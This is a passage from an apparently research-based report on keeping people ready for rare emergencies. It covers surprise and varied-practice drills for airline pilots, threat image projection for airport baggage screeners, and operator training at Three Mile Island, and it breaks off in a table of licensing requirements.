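However, the experiment changed both whether the pilots expected the emergency and what the emergency looked like. The researchers also did not report checking that the pilots were surprised, as Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Their own experiment used the same emergency whether or not the pilots expected it.

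Landman and colleagues first briefed 20 airline pilots on the standard procedure for recovering from a stall and let them practise it in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise, and half of them had the announced one first. In the announced version, the pilots knew they would stall when they passed a landmark. In the surprise version, the researchers falsely told them that this part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just as the stall began, the researchers asked for a rating on a motion-sickness scale placed away from the main displays.

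The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. They had practised the procedure shortly before, so skill decay can't explain the difference. But the sickness scale drew their eyes away from the instruments at the critical moment, so the result reflects distraction as well as surprise. It is still a fair test of readiness, because people are often looking elsewhere when a real failure happens.

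An experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, suggests the same. Fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The pilots were not also tested on a comparable stall that they expected, so some may have failed because they had not mastered the procedure rather than because they were surprised.

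### Thirty minutes of varied practice

If predictable drills leave this gap, varied and unannounced ones might close it. The group that ran the surprise-stall experiment tested this idea in 2018 with another 20 airline pilots, in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated aircraft was a light twin-propeller plane, which handled differently from the pilots' own airliners.

Such an aircraft becomes difficult to control when one engine loses power. The stronger engine swings the nose to one side and makes the aircraft roll. Pilots can counter this with the rudder on the tail and the ailerons on the wings, but both need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots, with one engine at full power, pilots cannot hold the aircraft straight. Adding power at that point makes the roll worse, though a pilot who is getting too slow may well want to do it.

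Both groups flew 14 short practice runs, about 30 minutes in total. An engine failed during six take-offs and four low passes over the runway, and the rudder was jammed or weakened during four more low passes. The researchers told the ten pilots in the predictable group beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same runs. The ten pilots in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. The timing of the failure, the affected side and the wind changed from run to run, and the types of failure alternated. The researchers explained each failure to these pilots after their first attempt at it, so both groups received the same instruction.

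The main test took place at a different airport. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each problem separately but had never had to land in this condition.

| Result of the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Came down elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
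| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| How well pilots felt they understood the events (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The difference in landings is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), although its true size is uncertain with only ten pilots per group. The varied group was no quicker to name the engine failure, but it flew the aircraft better. Its pilots kept the power low as they slowed down, while three pilots in the other group added power when the aircraft began to roll, which made things worse. Varied practice seems to have taught the first group how power, speed and control affect each other, which they could apply to a landing nobody had shown them.

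All 20 pilots had practised engine and rudder failures, so a trainer who measured coverage by listing types of failure would have counted both groups as fully covered. But only two of the ten pilots in the predictable group could use that practice when the failures happened together. The type of failure practised is therefore a poor guide to whether a drill covers a real emergency, which depends on what the pilot learned from it.

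During the drills, the varied group generally took longer to name the failures because they had to work them out for themselves. An airline that judged its training by how quickly pilots responded in the drills would therefore have preferred the predictable version, which led to worse landings.

The experiment included another surprise test, on a failure unrelated to the practice. From lift-off, the airspeed reading fell steadily further below the true speed. The groups did not differ significantly. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault, compared with 136 for the predictable group, and found the event slightly harder to understand. The researchers included this test as a control, because if the varied group had simply contained better pilots, or had become used to being surprised, it should have done better on this failure too.

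The same result limits what can be concluded about drills from the experiment. Half an hour of varied practice helped pilots apply principles they had practised to a new situation, but there is no clear sign that it prepared them for a failure based on different principles. A benefit is still possible, because the figures are consistent with the varied group being anywhere from 51 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower. Measuring the effect properly would take far more pilots.

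The main test had other weaknesses. Assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to the predictable group to balance experience. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice, which gave them some experience of the decisive problem, although the difference in landings remained significant without them. The varied group also received both more variety and less warning, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Finally, the tests came straight after practice, so the experiment did not measure how much of the advantage would remain months later, when a pilot might need the skill.

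### Training for surprise itself

An airline could instead prepare pilots for failures that share nothing with the drills by teaching them how to react to surprise. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a short routine for this and tried it with 40 KLM pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) reports that pilots who used it were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. All 40 pilots were volunteers. The researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the training to stay effective over time.

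The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar study by a researcher named Gillen, who tested 40 two-pilot crews in one high-altitude emergency and one low-altitude emergency. Trained crews did equally well in both, which Gillen took as a sign that the training works broadly, but two scenarios are a narrow basis for that conclusion. The study does suggest where such training might help. At high altitude, the crews who identified the problem correctly were the most likely to succeed, and Gillen cites research in which a strong startle impaired people's thinking for up to 30 seconds.

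Airlines cannot cover every failure by adding more drills, according to *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the FAA. Advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each, and as automation handles the common emergencies, those that remain will become rarer and less alike. The review recommends training pilots to adapt, but describes this ability as difficult to train and measure. An airline can check whether a pilot lowered the nose in a stall much more easily than whether the pilot has become adaptable.

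### What regulators ask of airlines

Regulators have responded to both the loss of manual skill and the failure to cope with surprise. Gan and Gan trace the US response to the loss of manual skill. In 2013 the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flight in training and in ordinary service. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise it. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA also had little ability to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had changed anything.

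Current US rules do set a minimum of recent practice, as nuclear regulators do for reactor operators. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days. This minimum is low. The long-haul captains in the 2014 simulator study by Haslbeck and colleagues, who worked for a European airline, averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90. That is more than three times the US minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside licensing limits. The rule also doesn't cover navigating without the computer or diagnosing failed instruments, where Casner and colleagues found the larger weaknesses.

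In 2015, both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines include surprise when they teach pilots to prevent and recover from loss of control. EU rules now require surprise and startle to be covered in that training, in crew cooperation training and in evidence-based training. However, NLR notes that there is limited knowledge of how to teach pilots to manage these reactions effectively.

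Repeatedly practising recovery from a full stall could get pilots used to ignoring the stall warning, which would be a case of harmful transfer. To prevent a stall, pilots have to respond to the warning immediately, but to practise recovery, they may have to deliberately fly on after it sounds. Instructors can reduce the risk by making clear whether a pilot is practising prevention or recovery, but that makes the exercise more predictable.

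Evidence-based training replaces part of the fixed list of manoeuvres with scenarios chosen for the individual pilot. Lilla, Niggemann and Netzel (2025), in *CPS prototype development for AI-based scenario adaptation in flight simulator training*, describe two simulator sessions. In the first, an instructor assesses the pilot, who also practises set manoeuvres. The second uses a realistic scenario that addresses the weaknesses found in the first and includes unexpected events. In principle this gives pilots the variety that helped in Delft. But someone has to design each scenario, and it can surprise the same pilot only once.

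### A prototype that adapts the scenario

Software could take over some of that work. Lilla and colleagues have built a prototype that adapts a simulator scenario to the person training. In their main example, a trainee first answers computer-based questions about stalls, some in free text, and then flies a standard stall in a simulator. The software records speed, altitude, heading and thrust five times a second, and scores how fast the trainee reacts, whether the corrections are right and how soon the aircraft is stable again.

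The software combines the results into three scores between 0 and 1. The total is 0.3 × knowledge + 0.4 × skill + 0.3 × attitude, where "attitude" stands for the reactions and corrections. It then changes the next scenario, for instance by starting the stall at a lower altitude or adding turbulence. A trainee with scores of 0.89, 0.70 and 0.635 gets a total of 0.74. Lilla and colleagues print 0.784 for this example, an arithmetic error that raises the grade from "minimum acceptable" to "adequate" in their scheme. If the running software made the same error, it could choose a scenario that was too hard.

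AI plays a small part so far. A pretrained language model picks out keywords from the free-text answers and compares them with an expert's answer. Fixed rules, with weights chosen by experts, then determine how the scenario changes. The prototype varies the conditions of a known emergency but does not invent new emergencies, whereas researchers have used language models to write whole scenarios for air traffic controllers. Varying the conditions may still be useful. In Delft, the varied group's practice differed mainly in timing, wind and the side of the failure, and a simple program could produce many combinations of these without AI.

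Two features of the design fit poorly with the evidence on surprise. The trainee is briefed on what has changed in the scenario before the adapted flight, and so gets little practice noticing or diagnosing a failure. The score also rewards a first control movement within two seconds of the stall warning. Reacting quickly is right in a stall, but the same rule would reward haste in a failure that calls for diagnosis, such as a false airspeed reading.

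Lilla and colleagues tested whether the software works, not yet whether it improves training. Students, none of them professional pilots, made 12 test flights. The scoring gave consistent results, and the connection to the simulator was fast enough. The study had no comparison group, no surprise test and no later check of what the students remembered. The researchers are collecting more data to replace the fixed rules with machine learning, and they plan to compare the two versions' transparency, adaptability and teaching effectiveness.

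## Airport X-ray screeners: fictional threats planted in live work

Airport screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage, get drills during their ordinary work, unlike pilots, who step into a simulator expecting something to go wrong. Every so often, the X-ray machine adds a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener catches it. Airports have used this technology, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years, and researchers have obtained about 1.2 million results from one airport alone.

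Threat image projection exercises only one part of a takeover, which is noticing that something is wrong. The screeners at that airport searched the images themselves, on machines without automated explosive detection, rather than supervising an AI system. Their results are therefore of little use for studying skill decay, but they are relevant to whether planted items keep people alert to rare events and how many items an employer needs for a reliable score.

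### From stored image to score

For 1 to 4 percent of bags, the software takes a random image from a library of threat X-rays and merges it into the bag's X-ray at a random position. A screener who sees a threat, such as a gun, presses a button to report it. If the gun was fictional, the screener immediately sees a message saying so and inspects the same bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If the screener does not press the button in time, a message reports the miss. If the screener presses it when the software has planted nothing, a message reports that too, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

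The system logs each planted image as a hit or a miss, and airports often total the results every six months. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they can return to screening.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these scores. The European airport it studied had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images. Some 600 to 650 images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each object appeared from four angles, so a library held only about 250 different objects. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year.

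Threat image projection is a simple kind of generated drill. People make the fictional threats and X-ray them, and software chooses which threat to insert into which bag and where. For checked baggage, the software can also show an entire fictional bag, because the screeners often cannot see the real one from where they sit. Some of these bags can be harmless, which makes it possible to count false alarms. Entire fictional bags would not work at the passenger checkpoint, where screeners would notice that the bag on the screen was not the one on the belt.

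### Why people overlook rare threats

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

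*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from such experiments, reported in 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but the direction was consistent. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

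Attention may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter 1,420 times each, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This was an online experiment with a tedious task, and screeners at a real checkpoint have more reason to concentrate. Still, the result fits with the Boeing 747 pilots whose minds wandered more and who made more navigation errors.

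A separate test is a poor way to measure how often screeners miss weapons because they are rare. If every fourth bag in the test contains a weapon, a screener has little reason to become reluctant to report one. The same screener may do worse at work, where weapons almost never appear, without having lost any skill. Planting fictional items in live work avoids this problem as long as they stay rare.

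### Whether planting threats reduces the effect

Planting threats also makes them less rare, which ought to reduce the prevalence effect. Early attempts to reduce it in the laboratory mostly failed. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but false alarms also rose.

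A later experiment, described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, found something similar with newly trained airport screeners. They searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets and the last, but common in the fourth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again. Some of it may have come from practice, since they had already searched all the other sets by the time they reached the last.

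*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closer to threat image projection, with planted targets scattered through the whole session. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the hit rate on genuine targets from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. False alarms stayed below 2 percent. The planted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them, though students who did get feedback performed better overall.

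These students met far more planted targets than any screener does. Targets appeared in 20 percent of their searches without planting and 40 percent with it, whereas airports raise the rate from almost nothing to a few percent. Psychologists demonstrate the prevalence effect at roughly the same rate as airports reach with planting. Most of the "rare" conditions in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues had targets in 2 to 5 percent of searches. The prevalence effect should therefore still affect screeners who receive planted images.

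That leaves open whether they are less affected than they would be with no planted images. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about baggage screening and found very poor detection of the rarest items. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in frequency improved it by about the same amount. If real screening works like the game, raising the frequency of threats from one in 10,000 bags to three in 100 could improve detection considerably.

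Direct evidence from airports is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. But they add that the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings produce it. Medical research is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases in a simulated breast-screening task gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen the images. This is a demanding comparison, because a second reader for every case is expensive. I think the evidence shows that frequent planted targets reduce misses in the laboratory, but a benefit at the rates used in airports is plausible rather than proven.

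### Threats that nobody planted

The students' results also suggest that planting one kind of target may not help people find other kinds. When all the planted targets were Ts, for example, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. The more often the researchers planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often and were less likely to overlook that letter altogether.

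An airport that plants mainly bombs might therefore teach screeners to look first for things that resemble those bombs. But Becker and colleagues chose T and O because the two letters look very different. Guns and knives have more features in common, and people may also search for "weapons" as a broad category. In the 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people improved even though the guns and knives in the training bursts were different from those in the main task.

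Other research has found that training teaches a narrower skill. The psychologist Arthur Kramer and his team trained 16 young adults to find knives in X-rayed luggage. The volunteers became more efficient, but the improvement did not carry over when the knives changed size, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. The experiment is only suggestive because it had so few volunteers and none were working screeners.

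A different approach is to teach people what belongs in a bag. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item. They could then search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out what they recognised. This resembles Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies for unknown faults, and trainers do not have to foresee the threat. Planted images could still be the test, provided some showed kinds of threat that nobody had trained on.

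### Planted threats that look planted

Software that puts a random object in a random place sometimes produces an image that could not be real. Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners about the flaws they had noticed in planted images, then asked another 51 to rate 600 such images from their own airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

| Problem | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat on loose items in a tray |
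|---|---|---|---|
| Threat in an unlikely position | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Threat at an unnatural angle | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artifacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any artifact or unrealistic scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

An artifact is a flaw in how the software combined the two images. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or float at a 45-degree angle above a laptop lying flat. An unrealistic scenario may have no such flaw, but it shows something an attacker is unlikely to do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

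Artifacts can make a drill too easy because the screener can notice the odd angle without recognising the bomb. The system still records a hit, although the same screener might have missed a real bomb packed neatly between two books. Over time, screeners could learn to search for badly merged images, which would raise their scores without making passengers safer.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same team (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Each image included the threat for some screeners but not for others. Threats were easier to find when they were at an unnatural angle, but not when they were in impossible positions. This may be because people have to recognise an object before they can see that it passes through another one.

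They estimate that screeners' miss rate for the badly angled threats would be 6.5 percentage points higher if the angles were natural. Only about one image in six had this problem, so correcting it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Leaving out bags with few contents had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so planting threats in nearly empty ones overstates how well screeners would do against a real attack.

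A fictional threat's realism depends more on where it is hidden than on how well the software draws it. An airport could plant more threats in full bags, but Riz à Porta and colleagues warn against leaving trays out entirely, since screeners might then stop looking at them carefully. The screeners' realism ratings can also miss flaws, because screeners can report only what they consciously notice, and few have seen a real bomb on an X-ray screen.

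### How many planted images a fair score needs

Even a perfectly realistic image gives little information about a screener if it is the only one. A screener who catches 80 percent of planted threats in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 13 to 19 of a given 20 by chance. A manager comparing two equally skilled screeners after 20 images each might therefore send one for retraining and congratulate the other.

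Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance, so a reliability of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variation is real. Psychologists often accept 0.7 for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

Buser and colleagues estimated the reliability of threat image projection from 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They randomly split each screener's results into two halves, correlated the two scores across screeners, and averaged the correlations over 10,000 such splits. A high correlation means that the same people do well in both halves.

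They then checked whether reliability grew with the number of images in the way the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The predictions matched the data well. On average, screeners needed 125 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The second figure can be calculated from the first. A test of 214 images is 1.71 times as long as one of 125, so its reliability is 1.71 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7), which is 0.80.

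For a shorter test of 20 images, *k* is 0.16 and the formula gives a reliability of only 0.27, so chance would account for nearly three-quarters of the differences between screeners. The figures will vary for other jobs, because reliability also depends on how much people differ. But an employer who can stage only a handful of drills a year, and scores each one as a pass or a fail, is unlikely to learn who is ready. A simulator session can partly make up for this by recording many details of a single failure.

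At this airport, the software planted a threat in 2.9 percent of bags. A screener would have to inspect about 4,300 bags to see the 125 planted images needed for 0.8, and about 16,600 to see the 481 needed for 0.9. The average screener saw 345 in half a year, enough for 0.8 but not for 0.9. Many saw fewer, and the number required grew over the four years.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw too few | Images needed, last half-year | Screeners who saw too few |
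|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

By the end of the study, the airport could not give four-fifths of its screeners a score reliable enough to justify individual consequences. One reason was that some of them had begun to work part-time in other areas or on newer machines outside the study. The other was that scores had risen. Once the average hit rate passed 90 percent, most screeners were close to the maximum and differed less from one another. Chance affected each score less than before, but it accounted for a larger share of the remaining differences.

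An easy drill is therefore a poor measure of individual screeners' performance. An earlier study, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), found the same problem. Among 333 checkpoint screeners with very high hit rates, scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 over seven months. Among 74 checked-baggage screeners, who had a more difficult set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

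### Better skill or familiar pictures

Scores may have risen because the screeners improved through training, experience or better recruitment, or because they learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with their data.

Familiarity with the planted objects is a serious possibility. By a rough calculation, a screener who saw 345 planted images every half-year would see 2,760 in four years. The two libraries held about 500 objects at any one time if they had none in common, and perhaps 650 over the whole period with 10 percent renewal. Each object would then appear to the same screener about four times, usually from a different angle and in a different bag. That is hardly enough to memorise a whole library, but a screener might remember a distinctive bomb.

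An airport could test this by comparing hit rates on new images with hit rates on older ones of similar difficulty. If screeners did equally well on both, familiarity would be an unlikely explanation. The same check would suit any drill programme that reuses its scenarios, since scores would rise whether people were improving or just remembering the scenarios.

Hit rates at the checkpoint also cannot separate skill from a readiness to press the button. A sensitivity index could, but an airport cannot calculate one without a false-alarm rate. The system counts how often a screener raises an alarm when nothing is planted, but many of these alarms concern real problems, such as a bottle over the liquid limit, and the system cannot separate them from false alarms. In the 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger, the combined rate ranged from 0 to 19 percent of bags across individual screeners.

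### Covert tests with real objects

Airports run covert tests, an outside check that most other employers lack. An auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint without the screeners knowing. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that did this regularly, and compared planted-image scores with the results of roughly 1,180 covert tests of about 470 screeners. They counted only tests with the item in the baggage, and adjusted for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine.

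Screeners with higher planted-image scores were more likely to find the real object. The odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the score. Screeners found the object in 79 percent of the tests, so a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average would find it roughly 85 percent of the time, and a screener one standard deviation below average roughly 72 percent. An earlier study found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

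Screeners detected planted images more often than real objects, so a screener who scored 90 percent on planted images would probably catch fewer than 90 percent of real threats. Buser and colleagues consider the scores useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, but not for estimating how many weapons get through.

"Predict" may be too strong a word here, because the researchers used planted images from both the six months before and the six months after each covert test. The airport also discussed the test result with the screener, so some of the agreement could come from what screeners learned from the test. A stricter study would use only images from before the test.

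Covert tests also have limits. Screeners had taken an average of about two and a half tests each, far too few to grade anyone individually. Auditors carried the same categories of object that the software planted, so the tests could not show how screeners would handle a kind of threat that neither used. Still, covert tests are the closest this field has to a comparison between drill scores and real events. The equivalent for a hospital or a software company would be a second, more realistic drill, designed without the makers of the first.

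### Side effects

When a screener reports a suspicious object and learns from the feedback message that the software planted nothing, the object is real and someone should search the bag. But a screener who has only met fictional bombs may take the message to mean that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues repeat this concern from earlier work by Schwaninger but don't estimate how often it happens. They recommend frequent covert tests, partly because these remind screeners that a threat can be real.

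"No planted image" means only that the object the screener flagged was not part of the drill, but the screener may take it to mean that the bag is safe. It would be clearer to tell the screener to treat the object as real until a search shows otherwise. The problem could be worse with planted errors in AI output, where a reviewer who learns that a suspected error was not planted may assume that the AI was right.

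Planted threats are at least unlikely to make screeners lose trust in their equipment, which Bainbridge worried artificial computer failures would do. A planted gun appears to come from a passenger, so finding many gives the screener no reason to think the X-ray machine is faulty.

### What a better generator would have to do

Software that creates new threat images could replace the library much faster than 10 percent a year. This would keep screeners from becoming familiar with the images, and might keep the images difficult enough to distinguish good screeners from weak ones. But if the results of the letter experiments apply here, new bombs that resembled the old ones would not broaden what screeners look for.

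Placement can be improved without creating new threats. The 2025 paper by Riz à Porta and colleagues points to existing algorithms that measure how cluttered and opaque a bag is, and the system could use these to choose more plausible hiding places. Newer scanners record bags in three dimensions, and researchers have used such images to find free space where a threat would fit without overlapping other objects.

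Images of invented threats would also need checks for physical accuracy that stored images mostly don't need. A stored image comes from an X-ray of a physical object, so its shape and density were right when someone recorded it. An AI model could draw a convincing bomb with the wrong density, and hence the wrong colour on the screen, and screeners would learn to look for something that does not exist. They would be unlikely to notice the error because they have seen so few real bombs. For the checked-baggage library in the 2005 study, police experts selected 64 bombs to represent different types, and eight X-ray specialists rated the difficulty of the bags. Checking thousands of generated images would take far more expert time, or an automatic check that experts had good reason to trust.

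## Reactor operators: trained for the accidents that planners had foreseen

Practice on one kind of failure can make people worse at handling another. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The emergency cooling started automatically, as it should, but operators who had learned to avoid a different danger turned it down and let the reactor overheat. The reactor would have been much safer if they had left the cooling alone.

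The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, found that minor equipment faults had started the accident and that the operators' response had made it serious. It then looked at why trained operators had responded that way.

### How a full tank hid a leak

In this type of reactor, water at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit carries heat away from the core, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, maintains the pressure. Operators learned to watch the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor had enough water, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979).

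They also learned not to let the tank fill completely with water, a condition they called "going solid". The steam normally in the tank acts as a cushion because it compresses much more easily than water. Without it, a small change in temperature can cause a large and possibly damaging swing in pressure.

At 4:00 that morning, the pumps supplying the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light responded to the electrical signal controlling the valve, not to the valve's position.

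The reactor was now losing water while the pressurizer filled up. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed other water up into the pressurizer. A leak almost anywhere else would have lowered the pressurizer's water level along with the pressure. The operators relied on the level, which this leak had raised.

The Kemeny Commission found that the operators "were conditioned to maintain the specified water level in the pressurizer" and worried about "going solid", or letting the system fill completely with water. They cut the emergency water flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page by a local campaign group, the system lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of its capacity. The pumps could have replaced that average loss of 320 gallons a minute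 at full flow, but not at the reduced rate.

The leak continued for more than two hours. The accident wrecked the reactor, and the commission estimated its cost at 1 to 2 billion dollars. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected a negligible effect on people's physical health.

### How much of this was the training

The commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. An untrained person who touched nothing would have handled the cooling better. The operators had learned a rule that was sound for ordinary operation, and they applied it in a situation where it was wrong.

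Training was one of several causes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The instruments showed pressure and temperature, but nothing directly indicated that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The written procedures were so confusing that an operator could read them as recommending the wrong action.

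We can't tell from a single accident how much each of these contributed, but an earlier accident makes it unlikely that this crew was simply careless. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, wrote a memo about a similar accident in which operators had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake. He warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. Since two crews made the same mistake, the cause was probably something they had in common, possibly their training, their procedures or the design of their plants.

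The planners had also concentrated on the wrong accidents. Regulators and industry had looked for the worst possible equipment failure and thoroughly studied the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe. Equipment has to respond to such a break automatically because people are too slow. Small leaks are more common and develop slowly enough for operators to affect the outcome, but the planners paid them much less attention.

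The Babcock & Wilcox simulator that Three Mile Island's operators trained on could not, at the time, show the pressurizer filling while the pressure fell. No instructor could have staged the accident on it, so more hours in the simulator would not have solved the problem.

A drill generator could repeat the planners' mistake if its designers set it to search for the worst accidents. It would find many in which the operator can do nothing useful. A better target is a failure in which the operator's decision changes the outcome, even if the failure looks minor at first.

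### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly organised by event. Operators worked out what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe or a stopped pump, and then followed the instructions for it. At Three Mile Island, the operators didn't realise for more than two hours that the valve was open, so they couldn't choose the right instructions.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures. The new procedures are symptom-based, which means operators respond to the measured condition of the plant even if no one has identified the cause.

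In the version that the manufacturer Westinghouse developed for its reactors, operators monitor six vital functions in order of priority:

1. keeping the nuclear reaction shut down
2. cooling the core
3. having somewhere for the heat to go
4. protecting the reactor vessel from damage
5. keeping the containment building sealed
6. having the right amount of water in the reactor system

For each function, the crew answers a short series of questions about instrument readings, and the answers determine the function's colour. If the water leaving the core is hotter than 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit, for example, core cooling is red, and the crew must interrupt most other work to restore it. Crews still have procedures for recognised accidents, because they eventually have to find and repair the fault.

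Operators now check four conditions before turning down the emergency pumps, the decision that went wrong in 1979. The water must be safely below its boiling point, the plant must be able to remove heat, the pressure must be stable or rising, and the pressurizer must hold enough water. Three Mile Island would have met only the last condition. Under these rules, the falling pressure and boiling water would have required the crew to leave the pumps running, even if they still believed that the valve was closed.

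Procedures for protecting the plant's main functions make crews less dependent on the foresight of scenario writers. A plant with 200 components that can each fail in one way has 19,900 possible pairs of failures, too many to rehearse. But those pairs all threaten the same few functions, so a crew that can protect each function has a reasonable chance of handling a pair that nobody thought of. The procedures also let the crew take over safely before it has finished diagnosing the fault.

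These procedures still depend on foresight, because someone has to choose the functions, readings and thresholds. They also require working instruments and equipment. In 2011, a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan knocked out the power, including the batteries for many of the instruments at reactors 1 and 2. Their operators could no longer read the symptoms that such procedures rely on.

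Crews also have to practise using the procedures on failures that trainers choose. A crew that has practised restoring core cooling only after pipe breaks may be slower to recognise a loss of cooling that begins with a faulty instrument. Varied drills are therefore still useful, but trainers can judge variety by which functions are at risk, which readings are misleading and what equipment is missing, rather than by the number of named accidents.

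### What US operators must do to keep their licences

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), as amended up to July 2026, requires operators to have done a minimum amount of recent work and to be tested regularly.

| Requirement for power-reactor operators | How often | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a licensed position | Every calendar quarter | Time on the job |
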